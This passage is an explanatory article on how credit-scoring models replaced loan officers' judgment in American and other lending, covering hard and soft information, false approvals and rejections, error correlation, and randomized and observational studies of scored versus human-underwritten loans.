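# How Bank Lending Errors Changed When Credit Models Replaced Local Judgment

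## How banks judge loans, and the kinds of mistake they make

Credit scoring uses statistics to predict whether a loan applicant will repay. For most of the twentieth century, that prediction came from a loan officer, a bank employee who dealt with applicants, gathered information about them and, where the bank allowed it, decided on the loan. In the last decades of the century, American lenders moved much of their underwriting (deciding whether to lend, how much and on what terms) to models built centrally from the records of past loans.

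Banks record whether each loan is repaid or defaults, so researchers can measure at least part of how the switch to credit models changed lenders' mistakes. Few other fields in which a handful of models replaced many people's judgment have such records. This makes the history of lending somewhat relevant to the newer question of how errors change when important decisions pass from many people to a single AI system.

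### The loan officer and the score

Loan officers had different information for different kinds of loans. Feldman (1997), in *Small Business Loans, Small Banks and a Big Change in Technology*, wrote that a local bank could learn about a small firm from talking with business owners around town, from activity in the firm's checking account, and from having lent to the firm before. Economists call lending based on such information relationship lending, because the bank builds up its knowledge over a long connection with the borrower.

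Mortgage lending was more rule-bound. According to *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2018), underwriters before 1990 applied "knockout rules", which set limits on measures such as the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, or the monthly payment relative to the borrower's income. Applications that met every limit were easy to decide. In marginal cases the underwriter had to judge whether, say, a large down payment made up for a high monthly payment. Underwriters could learn little about this from experience, because mortgage defaults are rare. An officer who makes 100 loans a year, of which 1 percent fail (invented figures), sees one default a year, which is too few to learn how much a strength in an application offsets a weakness.

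A credit score is a number computed from recorded data that ranks applicants by their estimated chance of default. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) describes how model builders make one. They collect old loans, traditionally including at least 1,500 that turned out badly, and label each "good" or "bad" by its outcome. They then look for facts known when the loans were made that separate the two groups. They usually use logistic regression, which treats the logarithm of the odds of repayment as a weighted sum of those facts. The weights are converted to points, and an applicant's score is the total. A typical model keeps only eight to fifteen facts, because most of the candidates overlap. The builders then test the model on loans they held back. One common measure, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, is the widest gap, at any score, between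 the share of bad borrowers who fall below that score and the share of good borrowers who do. It ranges from 0, for no separation between the groups, to 100, for complete separation.

FICO, the best-known American credit score, comes from the company Fair Isaac and commonly runs from 300 to 850. By the company's figures, about 40 percent of new accounts held by people scoring below 520 had serious repayment problems, compared with less than 1 percent for people scoring 760 or above.

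A lender that uses credit scores has to choose a cut-off, the score at which an application switches from rejection to approval, or choose two and have a person review the cases in between. The Minneapolis Fed's *Credit Scoring and Small Business Loans* describes a similar arrangement suggested by Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from American lenders: a light human review above 660, a full one from 620 to 660, and great caution below 620. Many lenders also permit overrides, human decisions that depart from the model's recommendation.

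A loan officer and a model can disagree even when they have the same facts. Under knockout rules, failing one test may be enough to reject an application before anyone looks at the rest, whereas under a points system, strengths can offset weaknesses. A model also treats identical files the same way, which two officers may not do.

### How scoring spread

Lenders first used credit scoring for small, similar loans that they made in large numbers. The Federal Reserve dates its first use to the late 1950s, in finance companies and the credit departments of large stores, while Stanton (1999), in *Credit Scoring and Loan Scoring*, dates it to the 1960s. By the end of the 1970s, most of the largest American banks and card issuers had scoring systems. These were largely proprietary, and each lender built its own from its customers' records.

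The first widely available "generic" credit scores appeared in 1987. They used only the files of credit bureaus, firms that pool repayment records from many lenders. A bank and its competitors could now all buy a score for the same person, even if none of them had dealt with that person before.

Mortgage lending followed in the mid-1990s, when Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae recommended bureau scores to lenders and each released software that underwrote loans automatically. By 2023, those two systems handled around two-thirds of new American mortgages (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025, *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*).

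Credit scoring came late to small firms because they differ so much from one another. A grocery and a software developer have little in common that a model could use. According to Berger and Frame's *Small Business Credit Scoring and Credit Availability* (2005), scoring these firms became possible with the discovery that the owner's personal credit record explains much of how a very small firm's loan turns out. Fair Isaac introduced its first small-business model in 1995, fitted to more than 5,000 applications that 17 large banks had received over five years. Multimillion-dollar business loans are still too few and too varied to standardize, and Stanton gives federally guaranteed loans on rental apartment buildings as a case where nobody yet had the data to build a useful model.

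### Three changes that often came together

"The move to scoring" covers three separate changes. A statistical model replaced human judgment of risk. Decisions moved from the local office to headquarters, or to software that headquarters controls. Many banks came to use the same model. Each change can happen without the others, and there is no reason to expect them all to affect mistakes in the same way.

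In the late 1990s, many large banks used outside credit-scoring models or scores for small-business loans without letting the scores decide applications automatically. Of 99 large banks that responded to a telephone survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta in January 1998, 62 scored small-business loans. Berger and Frame report that 87.1 percent of those 62 used an outside vendor's model or scores, but only 41.9 percent let the score approve or reject applications automatically. They distinguish "rules" banks, which buy scores and let them determine the decision, from "discretion" banks, which use their own models and also consider other factors. These labels are approximate, because every rules bank allows some overrides and every discretion bank rejects some applicants automatically.

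Banks could also centralize lending decisions without a model. Feldman describes large banks whose managers could not watch distant staff. These managers required every loan to meet fixed financial ratios and put any exceptions on a special monitoring list, so local staff learned to avoid making exceptions.

Of the two big automated mortgage systems, Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector used new, statistically derived rules from the start, while early versions of Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter mostly automated the existing manual guidelines. Lenders tended to adopt the system of whichever company they already sold loans to, so comparing early adopters is close to an experiment that separates the effect of the new rules from that of automation. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan find that Loan Prospector raised lending at high multiples of income by about 10 percent relative to Desktop Underwriter. Automation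 itself cut the time from application to closing by only about four days, so the new rules seem to have mattered much more than the speed.

| Arrangement | Statistical model? | Decision leaves the local officer? | Shared with other lenders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank imposing fixed ratios on its branches | No | Largely | No |
| Early Desktop Underwriter | No | For loans it accepts | Yes |
| Loan Prospector | Yes | For loans it accepts | Yes |
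| "Discretion" bank with its own model | Yes | Mostly not | No |
| "Rules" bank with a vendor's score | Yes | Yes, apart from overrides | Yes |

Some banks still use in-house models. *Using Credit Scores to Capture Regional Banks’ Portfolio Credit Risk* (2026) describes a Texas bank with about $1.7 billion in assets that rates small-business borrowers on its own scale from 0 to 350.

### Knowledge that does not travel

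Moving a loan decision to headquarters does harm only if the local officer knew something that headquarters cannot know. Economists therefore distinguish between hard and soft information. Hard information consists of facts that a bank can record, check and send to someone who never met the borrower, such as a tax return or payment history. Soft information comes from contact with the borrower and is difficult to document or to verify from a distance. Liberti and Petersen (2018), in *Information*, treat the two as ends of a continuum and warn that expressing information as a number does not make it hard. An officer can rate an applicant's honesty as 3 out of 5, but the rating is useless to a stranger unless both mean the same thing by 3.

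*Information Production and Capital Allocation* (Stein 2000) gives the standard account of how a bank is affected when its loan officers know things they can't prove. In Stein's example, a loan officer in Little Rock comes to believe that the president of a small company is honest, prudent and hardworking, but can't prove it in a report. If the officer runs the local bank, the belief is useful because the officer can lend on it. In a large bank, someone higher up may decide that prospects are better in Tulsa and cut Little Rock's funds. The officer then can't act on the belief or convince others of it, so the work of forming it is wasted. An officer who foresees this does less of that work, so the bank loses some knowledge because it is never gathered, as well as some because staff can't pass it on.

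In Stein's model, each of two offices has two possible projects, each equally likely to be good or bad. An officer's knowledge is useful when one of the office's projects is good and the other bad. Headquarters can sometimes detect that an office has two good projects, and then gives it all the money, leaving none for the other office. Each office has a one-in-four chance of having two good projects, so the reward for being informed falls by at most a quarter for the officer in the other office. In exchange for this modest loss, headquarters can move money to where it earns most. Stein shows only that the local arrangement can do better, depending on how strongly officers' effort responds to the reward.

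The result reverses with hard information. An officer who can prove that local borrowers are good can win a bigger budget, and so has more reason to investigate than an independent local banker has. But officers may then spend too much time writing reports and too little gathering information that does not fit in a report.

Evidence from inside banks broadly supports the mechanism. Liberti and Petersen's survey cites two studies of hierarchy. Liberti and Mian found that approvals relied less on soft information when more layers of hierarchy separated the officer from the approver, and Skrastins and Vig found that adding hierarchy to a branch reduced the soft information its officers produced. But officers don't always use discretion well. Several studies in the survey found that loans approved on discretion performed no better than others, and an officer who lends the bank's money may favor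 a friend. Still, some good borrowers "look bad on paper", as Liberti and Petersen put it, and a lender that relies only on paper records will turn them away.

### False approvals and false rejections

A bank makes a false rejection when it refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it, and a false approval when it lends to someone who defaults. Some studies call these type I and type II errors, respectively. Both labels apply in hindsight, and neither implies carelessness. Even the best-rated borrowers sometimes default, so a lender with an excellent model will still make false approvals.

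For a given quality of information, a lender can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. A higher cut-off refuses more people who would have defaulted and more who would have paid. DeYoung, Glennon and Nigro (2006), in *Borrower-Lender Distance, Credit Scoring, and the Performance of Small Business Loans*, give the condition under which lending pays. In slightly different notation, it is

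q · a · G > (1 − q) · b · L

where q is the share of applicants who would repay, a and b are the chances of approving a good and a bad applicant, G is the gain on a repaid loan and L the loss on a default. Anything that raises G, such as cheaper processing, makes it worthwhile to approve riskier people. Defaults can therefore rise after a bank adopts scoring even if nobody's judgment got worse.

Defaults are also easier for a bank to see than false rejections, which makes the two errors hard to compare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people apply and 900 of them would repay. The bank approves 700, of whom 30 default. It can see that its default rate is 4.3 percent, but not that 230 of the 300 people it refused would have repaid, because they never received a loan to repay. Now suppose the bank becomes stricter and approves only 400 people, of whom 8 default. Its default rate falls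 to 2 percent, which makes it look much more accurate, but its false rejections rise to 508 and its total errors rise from 260 to 516. The stricter policy earns more only if a default costs the bank more than about 12.6 times what a good loan brings in.

Credit models, like the loan officers they replace, lack information on how refused applicants would have repaid. Berger and Frame explain that the builders of the first small-business models started with "fully seasoned" loans, which were old enough for their outcomes to be known. A lender had already screened and approved all of these borrowers. If officers approved people with weak records only when they had good reasons that the data didn't record, then the borrowers with weak records in the data are unusually reliable, and a model fitted to them will underestimate the risk of the next applicant with the same record. Credit bureau files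 help a little, because a refused applicant may borrow elsewhere, though on different terms. Statisticians can also estimate the missing outcomes using methods known as reject inference, but these depend on assumptions that the lender cannot check with its own data. A lender can observe some of these outcomes directly by lending to applicants it would normally refuse, but this costs money.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

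Suppose that a bank could see all its mistakes, and that a model made fewer of them than its officers did. It would still need to know whether the mistakes arrive together. The tendency of separate lending decisions to be wrong together is error correlation. (It differs from default correlation, the tendency of borrowers to default at the same time, which a recession can produce even when every loan was sensible.)

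Take n decisions, each wrong with probability p, and let r be the correlation between the errors in any two of them. At r = 0, one mistake tells you nothing about the next; at r = 1, all the decisions are right or wrong as a block. The variance of the share that is wrong is

p(1 − p)[r + (1 − r)/n]

The second term in the brackets shrinks as n grows because independent errors average out. The first term does not shrink, because it reflects what the decisions have in common, such as a wrong weight in a shared model, and each additional loan repeats the same error.

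In a hypothetical example with 1,000 loan decisions, officers are wrong 10 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The standard deviation of the share wrong is then about 0.95 percentage points. A model is wrong only 6 percent of the time, but its errors have a correlation of 0.1, so the standard deviation is about 7.5 points. On average, the model makes 60 mistakes and the officers make 100. But a batch with 15 percent of decisions wrong is practically impossible for the officers, at more than five standard deviations above their average, while it is only 1.2 above the model's. With a million decisions, the officers' standard deviation would fall to 0.03 points, but the model's would stay at about 7.5. A lender with ample capital might reasonably still choose the model for its lower average, but a lender that a single bad batch could ruin might not.

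Local officers' errors are correlated too, although this comparison sets their correlation at zero. Officers in one town watch the same local economy, and underwriters learned the craft from older underwriters. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan note that long before automation, Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's manual guidelines were the benchmark across the mortgage industry, even for loans that lenders meant to keep. If the officers' errors have a correlation of just 0.01, their standard deviation rises from 0.95 points to 3.1. At 0.05 it is 6.8 points, nearly as high as the model's, and the officers are still wrong more often than the model.

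## Randomized trials of scoring against human underwriters

Lenders that adopted scoring early differed from other lenders in size, customers and appetite for risk, so a gap between the two groups' default rates is weak evidence on whether models work better than human judgment. A lender can make a much cleaner comparison by randomly assigning each application to a person or a model, so that both get the same mix of applicants on average. Few lenders have done this and let researchers study the results.

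### A car lender's experiment

*When Models Fail* (Khoei 2025) reports that about 90 percent of American car loans go through the dealer who sells the car. The dealer sends the buyer's application to several lenders, and the interested ones bid for the loan.

In 2013, one of the ten largest American car lenders launched a system that could underwrite car loans without staff. The lender kept its human underwriters and randomly assigned each application, with equal odds, to the system or to a human underwriter. It assigned about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships this way, and about 140,000 became loans. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared how the two sets of loans turned out. The borrowers were risky, with an average interest rate of about 19 percent, and 23 percent had defaulted by the time the data ended.

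Staff followed guidelines that sorted applications into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate. The automated system put the risk factors into an equation with weights from a regression. The staff didn't know the borrowers. Khoei writes that a credit analyst at American car lenders in general works from the application and the credit bureau's file, and may call the dealer to clear up an inconsistency. So the experiment compares a model with human judgment when both rely mainly on paperwork. It doesn't test what a bank loses by taking decisions away from a loan officer who has known the borrower for years.

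Jansen and colleagues measure a loan's profit as the present value of everything the lender collects, minus the price it paid for the loan, as a percentage of that price. Loans underwritten by staff earned 26.4 percent, and the automated system's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, an improvement of 10.2 percent. The system's loans also defaulted less often, by 1.6 percentage points, or 6.8 percent. About 41 percent of the loans were still being repaid when the data ended, so their profit is partly a forecast. But the gain was 2.5 points among the roughly 19,000 loans whose scheduled term had ended by then, so the result does not depend on the forecasts. The system made about half of the loans, so it did not avoid defaults by lending less.

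Some of the extra profit came from higher interest rates. The automated system charged 0.44 percentage points more on average, or 0.29 points more on loans with similar characteristics. When Jansen and colleagues presented the study in 2021, they reported the interest and default gaps separately and did not divide the profit between them. A rough calculation puts an upper limit on the share due to higher rates. On a six-year loan at 19 percent, an extra 0.44 points brings in about 1.8 cents per dollar lent if the borrower makes every payment on schedule. Many of these borrowers defaulted and about a third paid off early, so the true figure is probably nearer 1.2 cents. The total gain was 2.7 cents, so higher rates probably account for a bit under half of it, and at most two-thirds.

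A higher rate moves money from borrower to lender, so the lender can gain from it without judging risk better. The fall in defaults during the experiment is better evidence of improved judgment, especially because higher payments should, if anything, make default more likely.

### Why staff did worse

One explanation is that underwriters had an incentive to make loans that were bad for the lender. In discussion slides that share the study's title, *Rise of the Machines*, Indarte (2021) reports that underwriters earned about $41 per contract on average, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. They earned the per-contract pay only if the dealer accepted their bid, which was more likely at a lower interest rate.

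The lender's rules limited how far staff could cut rates for risky borrowers. A loan to such a borrower needed an exception and a higher rate if it exceeded 125 percent of the car's value. Staff could still offer good terms just below 125 percent, and their loans bunched there. Their borrowers just below the limit were more likely to have a past bankruptcy than their other borrowers near it. Even so, staff discounted rates relative to the automated system by about 0.27 points more just below the limit than just above it.

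Jansen and colleagues compare loans just below the limit, between 124.5 and 125 percent of the car's value, with other loans between 122.5 and 127.5 percent. Among those other loans, the automated system's were about 1 percentage point less likely to default within 36 months than the human underwriters', a difference that could be chance. Just below the limit, the system's advantage was 8 points larger. The extra advantage had not appeared after 12 months and became clear only at 24, long after the lender had paid the commission. Staff do not seem to have inflated the cars' values to get under the limit. Jansen and colleagues checked this by predicting each car's value from its age, mileage and model.

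This striking failure explains little of the overall result. According to the 2021 slides, the automated system's loans were still 2.3 points more profitable in the rest of the band, close to the 2.7 points for the whole sample.

The other proposed explanation is that some applications have too many interacting parts for a person to weigh well. Jansen and colleagues call a loan complex if a model fitted to earlier loans tends to predict the outcome of similar loans badly. One might expect people to do relatively well on these loans, where the recorded facts are least informative. In fact, they fell further behind. The gap was also larger for riskier borrowers. Among those in the worst third for both credit score and debt relative to income, the automated system's profit was 5.3 points higher, against 2.6 points among those in the best third for both. (The abstract of *Rise of the Machines*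 describes the two sides' performance on low-risk, less complex loans as similar, which seems generous to the staff given that 2.6.)

Indarte points out that the two explanations are hard to separate, because complex loans may also be easier to manipulate. If pay was the main problem, the lender could have kept its staff and recovered much of the profit by changing the commission or replacing the sharp limit with a gradual one, but if the staff had too many facts to weigh, changing their pay would not have helped much.

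### What loan officers use and what they miss

*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) gives more direct evidence on how people weigh facts. It studies a Chinese small-business lender, and Liu had access to all the hard information that the loan officers saw. The lender assigned borrowers to officers at random, so differences between officers' decisions could not come from differences in their customers.

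Liu fitted one model to predict whether borrowers would repay, and a separate model for each officer to predict that officer's decisions. The repayment model used 147 variables, while the officers' decisions depended on only 25 to 56. Officers also combined those variables in a simpler way. A weighted sum reproduced 83 to 92 percent of the variation in the officer models' predictions, but only 66 percent of the variation in the repayment model's predictions. The rest of the repayment model's variation came from nonlinear effects and interactions between variables, which the officers mostly ignored. For instance, a debt might hypothetically be dangerous only for a firm with seasonal sales.

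Loan officers also overreacted to large negative figures in borrowers' accounts, giving these borrowers smaller loans than their risk justified. Of the borrowers who defaulted, 28.1 percent had at least one such figure, compared with 15.8 percent of those who repaid, so it is a real but weak warning sign. At a hypothetical overall default rate of 10 percent, only about one in six borrowers with such a figure would default.

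To estimate the cost of these errors, Liu simulated reassigning the larger amounts to the borrowers the model rated most likely to repay, using loans that the model had not been fitted to. The lender's profit rose by at least 38 percent in the simulation. This result depends on estimates of how borrowers would have coped with loans of a different size from the ones they got.

The officers could phone borrowers and gather soft information that the model lacked. The part of their decisions that hard information could not explain strongly predicted how the loans turned out. They gathered more soft information after seeing an alarming figure, so the same figures that distorted their use of the accounts also helped them decide whom to call. Liu got the best results by fitting the model to loans made by the officers who were best at gathering soft information, so that the model reflected some of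 what they had learned.

At another lender, the officers' extra knowledge seems to have been worth more than a model's ability to process hard information. A World Economic Forum article (2014) describes a comparison covering about 32,000 borrowers, in which the algorithm had over 700 pieces of hard information on each. Some officers did worse than the algorithm, but the average officer added yearly profit equal to three times his pay. Together with Liu's findings, this suggests that a model with a large advantage in processing hard information may still make worse loans than officers, depending on what the officers can find out and how well they use it, both of which vary by lender.

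### An African bank tries bureau scores

Staff in the car lender's experiment worked mainly from paper. *Credit Scoring vs. Expert Judgment* (Gietzen 2017) reports a trial at an African bank whose loan officers visited the borrower's business. The bank made loans averaging about $600 to very small firms, at interest rates above 60 percent a year. The officer looked over the premises and drew up a rough balance sheet with the applicant. A committee that included the officer then decided on the loan.

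From May to August 2015, the bank replaced much of this process at a randomly chosen half of its 28 branches. At these branches, a score based only on credit bureau records determined whether applicants were accepted, rejected, or examined in the old way. People with no useful record were examined in the old way. Staff could override the recommendation with management's approval. The other branches kept the old process, in which officers could read the bureau's report but did not see a score. In September, the bank extended scoring to every branch.

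The rejection rate was about 6 percentage points higher at the scoring branches, a large difference for a bank that had been rejecting only about 5 or 6 percent of applications. When the other branches adopted scoring in September, their rejection rate rose too and the difference disappeared, which is good evidence that scoring caused it.

The effect on repayment is less certain. After adjusting for location and local competition, Gietzen estimates that borrowers from the scoring branches were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fall more than 30 days behind at some point. Gietzen correctly concludes that loan quality did not fall by a statistically significant amount, but with only 28 branches the margin of error is wide, from about 3 points better to 9 points worse. This range rules out a disastrous decline in loan quality, but a substantial one is still possible.

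The numbers below cover the four months of the trial. In the branches without scoring, the system produced a recommendation for each applicant with a bureau record, but nobody at the branch saw it.

| | Branches using officer judgment | Branches using scores |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who fell over 30 days behind | 21.6% | 24.8% |
| Applications the system would reject | 1,728 | 1,735 |
| Share of these that staff approved | 89% | 63% |
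| Share of those approved who fell over 30 days behind | 27.3% | 27.1% |

These figures help measure false rejections, which lenders normally can't see. Officers in the judgment branches approved 89 percent of the people the system would have refused, so Gietzen could observe how they repaid. About 27 percent of these borrowers fell more than 30 days behind, compared with 22 percent of all borrowers at those branches. The people the score would have refused were therefore only slightly riskier, and nearly three-quarters of those who received loans never fell that far behind.

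Staff in the scoring branches refused many more of these applicants, but those they approved repaid no better than those approved in the judgment branches. The additional people they refused were therefore probably about as reliable as the rest of the group. Gietzen also concludes that the bank made a considerable number of false rejections.

Because staff overrode most of the recommended rejections (the 63 percent in the table), the trial measured lending by officers who received a score and often ignored it, not the effect of a score acting alone. Staff often had good reason to override, because the records showed old loans as unpaid when the borrower had repaid them. But Gietzen's interviews also found officers who distrusted the computer, and officers' pay depended partly on how much they lent.

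Gietzen argues that scoring was still profitable because it made applications cheaper to process. The calculation assumes that late payment did not change and, because the bank had no direct measure of the savings, that scoring cut operating costs by a tenth. For a $600 loan with a 7 percent profit margin, these assumptions imply a net gain of about $11. If late payment really did rise by 3.2 percentage points, the gain would disappear once each extra late borrower cost the bank about 59 percent of the loan. That would be a large loss on a late payment, so the conclusion probably holds. But if the rise was at the upper end of the margin of error, a loss of about a fifth of the loan would erase the gain.

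### What a trial cannot show

All of these studies compared the people and the model under the same economic conditions. This makes the comparisons fair, but the results hold only for those conditions. Khoei notes that the car lender's experiment took place in stable times. An equation fitted to past loans might do well in such years and badly when the relationship between the recorded facts and repayment changes.

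Khoei compares automated and human decisions on American car loans made before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The lenders did not assign loans at random, so Khoei compares borrowers on either side of the credit scores at which Nissan's and Volkswagen's finance companies became abruptly more likely to automate the decision. Automated and human decisions led to similar default rates before the pandemic, but after it began, automated loans were 14.3 percentage points more likely to default within 36 months.

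The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Only 2.7 percent of the loans in the sample defaulted within 36 months, and crossing a threshold raised the chance of automation by only about 8 percentage points. The method therefore multiplies a small difference in defaults, and any error in it, more than tenfold. A second comparison, between fully automated lenders and lenders that also used staff, gives a more plausible estimate of 2.6 percentage points, though those lenders may have differed in other ways. Khoei finds that staff responded to the pandemic with smaller loans and shorter terms, while the automated systems lent much as before. The gap narrowed over the next three years, probably because lenders refitted their models to newer data.

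Trials also give applicants and dealers little chance to adapt. The African trial lasted four months, and the bank did not announce it. The car lender's experiment ran longer, but a dealer who worked out what improved an application's result under the automated system would have benefited on only half of the applications. Once a lender automates every decision, that knowledge is worth twice as much and is easier to acquire. Indarte similarly asks whether competitors' adoption of such systems might eliminate the extra profit.

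Finally, an average default rate does not show whether errors cluster. In the car lender's experiment, about 23.5 percent of the loans underwritten by staff defaulted, compared with 21.9 percent of those underwritten by the automated system. A model whose loans default at 18 percent in nine batches and 57 percent in the tenth also averages 21.9 percent, so it would look better in a trial than staff whose loans default at 23.5 percent in every batch. Nothing suggests that the car lender's system behaved like this, but the average could not rule it out.

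Another limitation is that the experiment tested only one automated system, while its results for staff averaged over the habits of many underwriters. More loans cannot fix this. Some 70,000 loans are plenty for measuring how well that system did in those years, but not how well other systems the lender might have built would have done. Another system might have given some factor a badly wrong weight. Jansen and colleagues' margins of error allow for similar outcomes among loans from the same month or dealership, but they cannot allow for differences between possible systems.

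## Small-business loans made by score instead of local knowledge

Small-business lending is a harder test for scoring than car lending because loan officers often know the borrowers. Much of the evidence comes from banks that chose whether to adopt scoring, so it isolates the effect of scoring less well than the randomized trials do, but it covers many more lenders.

### Defaults at banks that adopted scoring

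DeYoung and colleagues used a random sample of 29,577 loans that American banks made between 1984 and 2001 under the main loan program of the Small Business Administration, a federal agency. The program serves firms that can't get ordinary credit. The bank picks the borrower, and the agency covers part of any loss, about 80 percent on average in this sample. The average borrower had 12 employees.

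They followed each loan quarter by quarter until the borrower paid it off or defaulted, or the data ended. They then estimated how distance and scoring changed the chance of default in a given quarter, holding constant factors such as the firm's age, the loan's length and the bank's size. About 15 percent of the loans eventually defaulted, with 0.9 percent defaulting in an average quarter.

The study measures distance as a straight line between the zip codes of the borrower and the lending office. Its data on scoring come from the Atlanta Fed's 1998 survey, which recorded whether a large bank scored at least some of its small-business loans, but not which ones. The study can therefore compare scoring banks with other banks, but not scored loans with unscored ones.

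Each doubling of distance raised the chance of default in a quarter by only about 2.4 percent, for example from 0.90 percent to 0.92 percent. Scoring had a larger effect: at the same distance, loans from banks that used credit scoring were 22.7 percent more likely to default in a quarter, a chance of about 1.1 percent instead of 0.9 percent.

But the effect of scoring depended on how far the borrower was from the bank. The table below shows the relative odds of default, calculated from the study's coefficients. The baseline of 100 is a loan to a nearby borrower from a bank that didn't use scoring.

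| Distance from lending office | Banks without scoring | Scoring banks |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 miles | 100 | 133 |
| 25 to 50 miles | 114 | 131 |
| Over 50 miles | 130 | 128 |

DeYoung and colleagues conclude that scoring dampens the harm done by distance. A less flattering description also fits: scoring banks' loans defaulted about equally often at every distance, and about as often as other banks' most distant loans. It is as if these banks knew no more about a firm down the road than about one in another state. (The study states that scoring cut defaults by about 5.4 percent beyond 50 miles, but that figure seems to compare scoring banks' distant loans with their own nearby ones. The effect of scoring itself at that distance is close to zero.)

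Banks that used credit scoring lent to many distant firms. In 2001, the median distance to the borrower in the sample was 142 miles for their loans and 12 miles for other banks' loans. DeYoung, Frame and colleagues (2010) attribute at least half of the acceleration in lending distances after 1993 to scoring.

One reason to be careful with the 22.7 percent figure is that most of it comes from statistical adjustment. Scoring banks made 4,747 of the sampled loans from 1995 on, and 568 of those defaulted. About 549 would have defaulted at the rates of other banks' loans from the same years, so the raw difference is only 3.5 percent. The adjusted figure is larger, probably because most scoring banks were big, and big lenders otherwise had fewer defaults. Adjusting for size is sensible, and the effect is still about 18 percent among banks with over $1 billion in assets. But because adjustment increases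 the estimate so much, the estimate depends on having adjusted for the right things.

Second, the gap was about 17 percent for loans of up to $100,000 and 35 percent for larger ones. The wider gap on larger loans is odd, because *Credit Scoring and the Availability, Price, and Risk of Small Business Credit* (Berger, Frame and Miller, 2002) reports that many lenders used scores only for loans below $100,000. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that scores work badly for larger, more complex firms. Some of the gap may also come from something else that scoring banks did, such as taking decisions away from their branches.

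### Worse judgment or cheaper decisions

If scoring did raise defaults, the scores may have been less accurate than loan officers' judgment, or the banks may have knowingly lent to riskier firms because each decision cost less to make.

An example with invented figures shows how the second explanation works. Suppose a bank earns $4,000 on a small loan if the borrower repays and loses $20,000 if the borrower defaults, before the cost of deciding whether to lend. If a loan officer's review costs $2,000, the bank breaks even on a borrower with an 8.3 percent chance of default. If using a score cuts that cost to $200, the break-even chance rises to 15.8 percent. The bank should now lend to many firms it was right to refuse before, so its default rate will rise.

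Banks in the sample seemed to accept more defaults when defaults cost them less. A guarantee covering 90 percent of the loss instead of 80 was associated with a 4.8 percent higher chance of default each quarter. This effect came from the large banks, and at small banks it was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The two explanations imply different amounts and prices of credit. A bank that chose to serve riskier firms would make more loans at higher average interest rates, whereas a bank that mistook risky firms for safe ones would have no reason to charge them more. Berger and colleagues tested this by combining the Atlanta Fed's survey with Federal Reserve data on individual loans from 1995 to 1997. For loans under $100,000, they found that scoring was associated with more credit, higher average prices and greater risk. They also cite an estimate by Frame, Srinivasan and Woosley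 that scoring raised the share of such loans in large banks' portfolios by 8.4 percentage points in 1997.

Berger and colleagues explain the higher prices by dividing borrowers into two groups. "Nonmarginal" borrowers would get a loan with or without scoring, while "marginal" borrowers gain or lose access because of it. The average price can rise even if every existing customer pays less. For instance, if the rate for 100 existing borrowers falls from 10 percent to 9.8 percent and 25 new borrowers pay 13 percent, the average rises to about 10.4 percent.

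This is fairly good evidence that banks knew they were taking on more risk, but it does not show that their judgment was as good as before. Berger and colleagues assume that a bank adopts scoring because it lowers costs, improves accuracy, or both, so a bank could adopt a score that is much cheaper but somewhat less accurate.

DeYoung and colleagues also prefer the cheaper-decisions explanation, because interest rates predicted defaults best in the parts of the sample with many scored loans, such as loans from large banks and loans to distant firms. This suggests that scoring banks priced risk well. It is weaker evidence than the amount and price of credit, because those parts of the sample differ from the rest in many other ways. A bank can also charge the right premium for a visible risk, such as a poor payment record, while missing risks that a neighbor would know about.

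The study's other details fit lost knowledge better than cheaper decisions. If cheaper decisions caused the extra defaults, the gap in defaults should be largest for the smallest loans, where the cost of a review takes up more of the profit, but it was larger for big loans. Defaults should also have risen among distant borrowers, and they did not. Cheaper decisions can explain this only if scoring also improved judgment of distant firms by just enough to cancel the effect. The pattern in the table needs no such assumption if scoring banks stopped using what their officers knew about nearby firms.

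Both probably happened. If so, the rise in defaults overstates how much judgment got worse and leaves out a benefit. Most borrowers repaid even in this risky program, so a bank that lent to more of these firms also turned away fewer that would have repaid.

### What officers near the borrower know

If banks that switched to scoring lost local knowledge, lenders that kept it should have done better. *Loan default rates lower in rural communities* (2012), a University of Kansas article, describes DeYoung's work on 18,000 government-backed loans, most of them made before small-business scoring spread. Rural banks had lower default rates. DeYoung credits close-knit communities, where bankers learn about local firms without paying for the information. That is plausible, but people in a small town may also try harder to repay because their neighbors would hear about a default.

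Researchers can measure a loan officer's own knowledge more directly when the bank records it separately. Some banks let loan officers revise a firm's score, for example when they think the firm deserves credit despite missing a requirement. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, follow earlier work by Agarwal and Hauswald in treating these subjective revisions as the soft part of the bank's assessment. They also cite Agarwal and Hauswald's finding that banks rely more on hard information for more distant borrowers.

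*Hardening Soft Information* (Filomeni, Udell and Zazzaro, 2016) cites Agarwal and Hauswald's finding that a large American bank was more likely to leave loan decisions to its officers when their branch was far from headquarters. Officers at distant branches also wrote more detailed notes to support their recommendations, as long as they had real authority over the loan.

Filomeni and colleagues found a different pattern at a large European bank, where officers could add soft information to a firm's rating by answering a fixed questionnaire or by proposing an override, with written reasons, for headquarters to review. Officers far from headquarters proposed fewer overrides and gave more favorable answers to the questionnaire. The two banks may differ because of who made the final decision. Officers have more reason to write a careful note when they can act on it themselves than when a distant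 reviewer may reject it.

The European bank had turned its officers' impressions into numbers, but the numbers were still soft information. Among firms with the same final rating, those whose branch was farther from the office that approved the loan received less credit. The approving managers seem to have trusted a rating less when it came from a more distant branch.

*Authority, Information, and Credit Terms* (Bellucci, Borisov and Zazzaro, 2023) examines a medium-sized Italian bank whose branches could decide on a credit line only if it was below a certain size. In 2005 the bank raised this limit at some branches, which moved authority over some existing credit lines from headquarters to local officers. The study compares these credit lines with ones the change did not affect, using data from September 2004 and September 2006.

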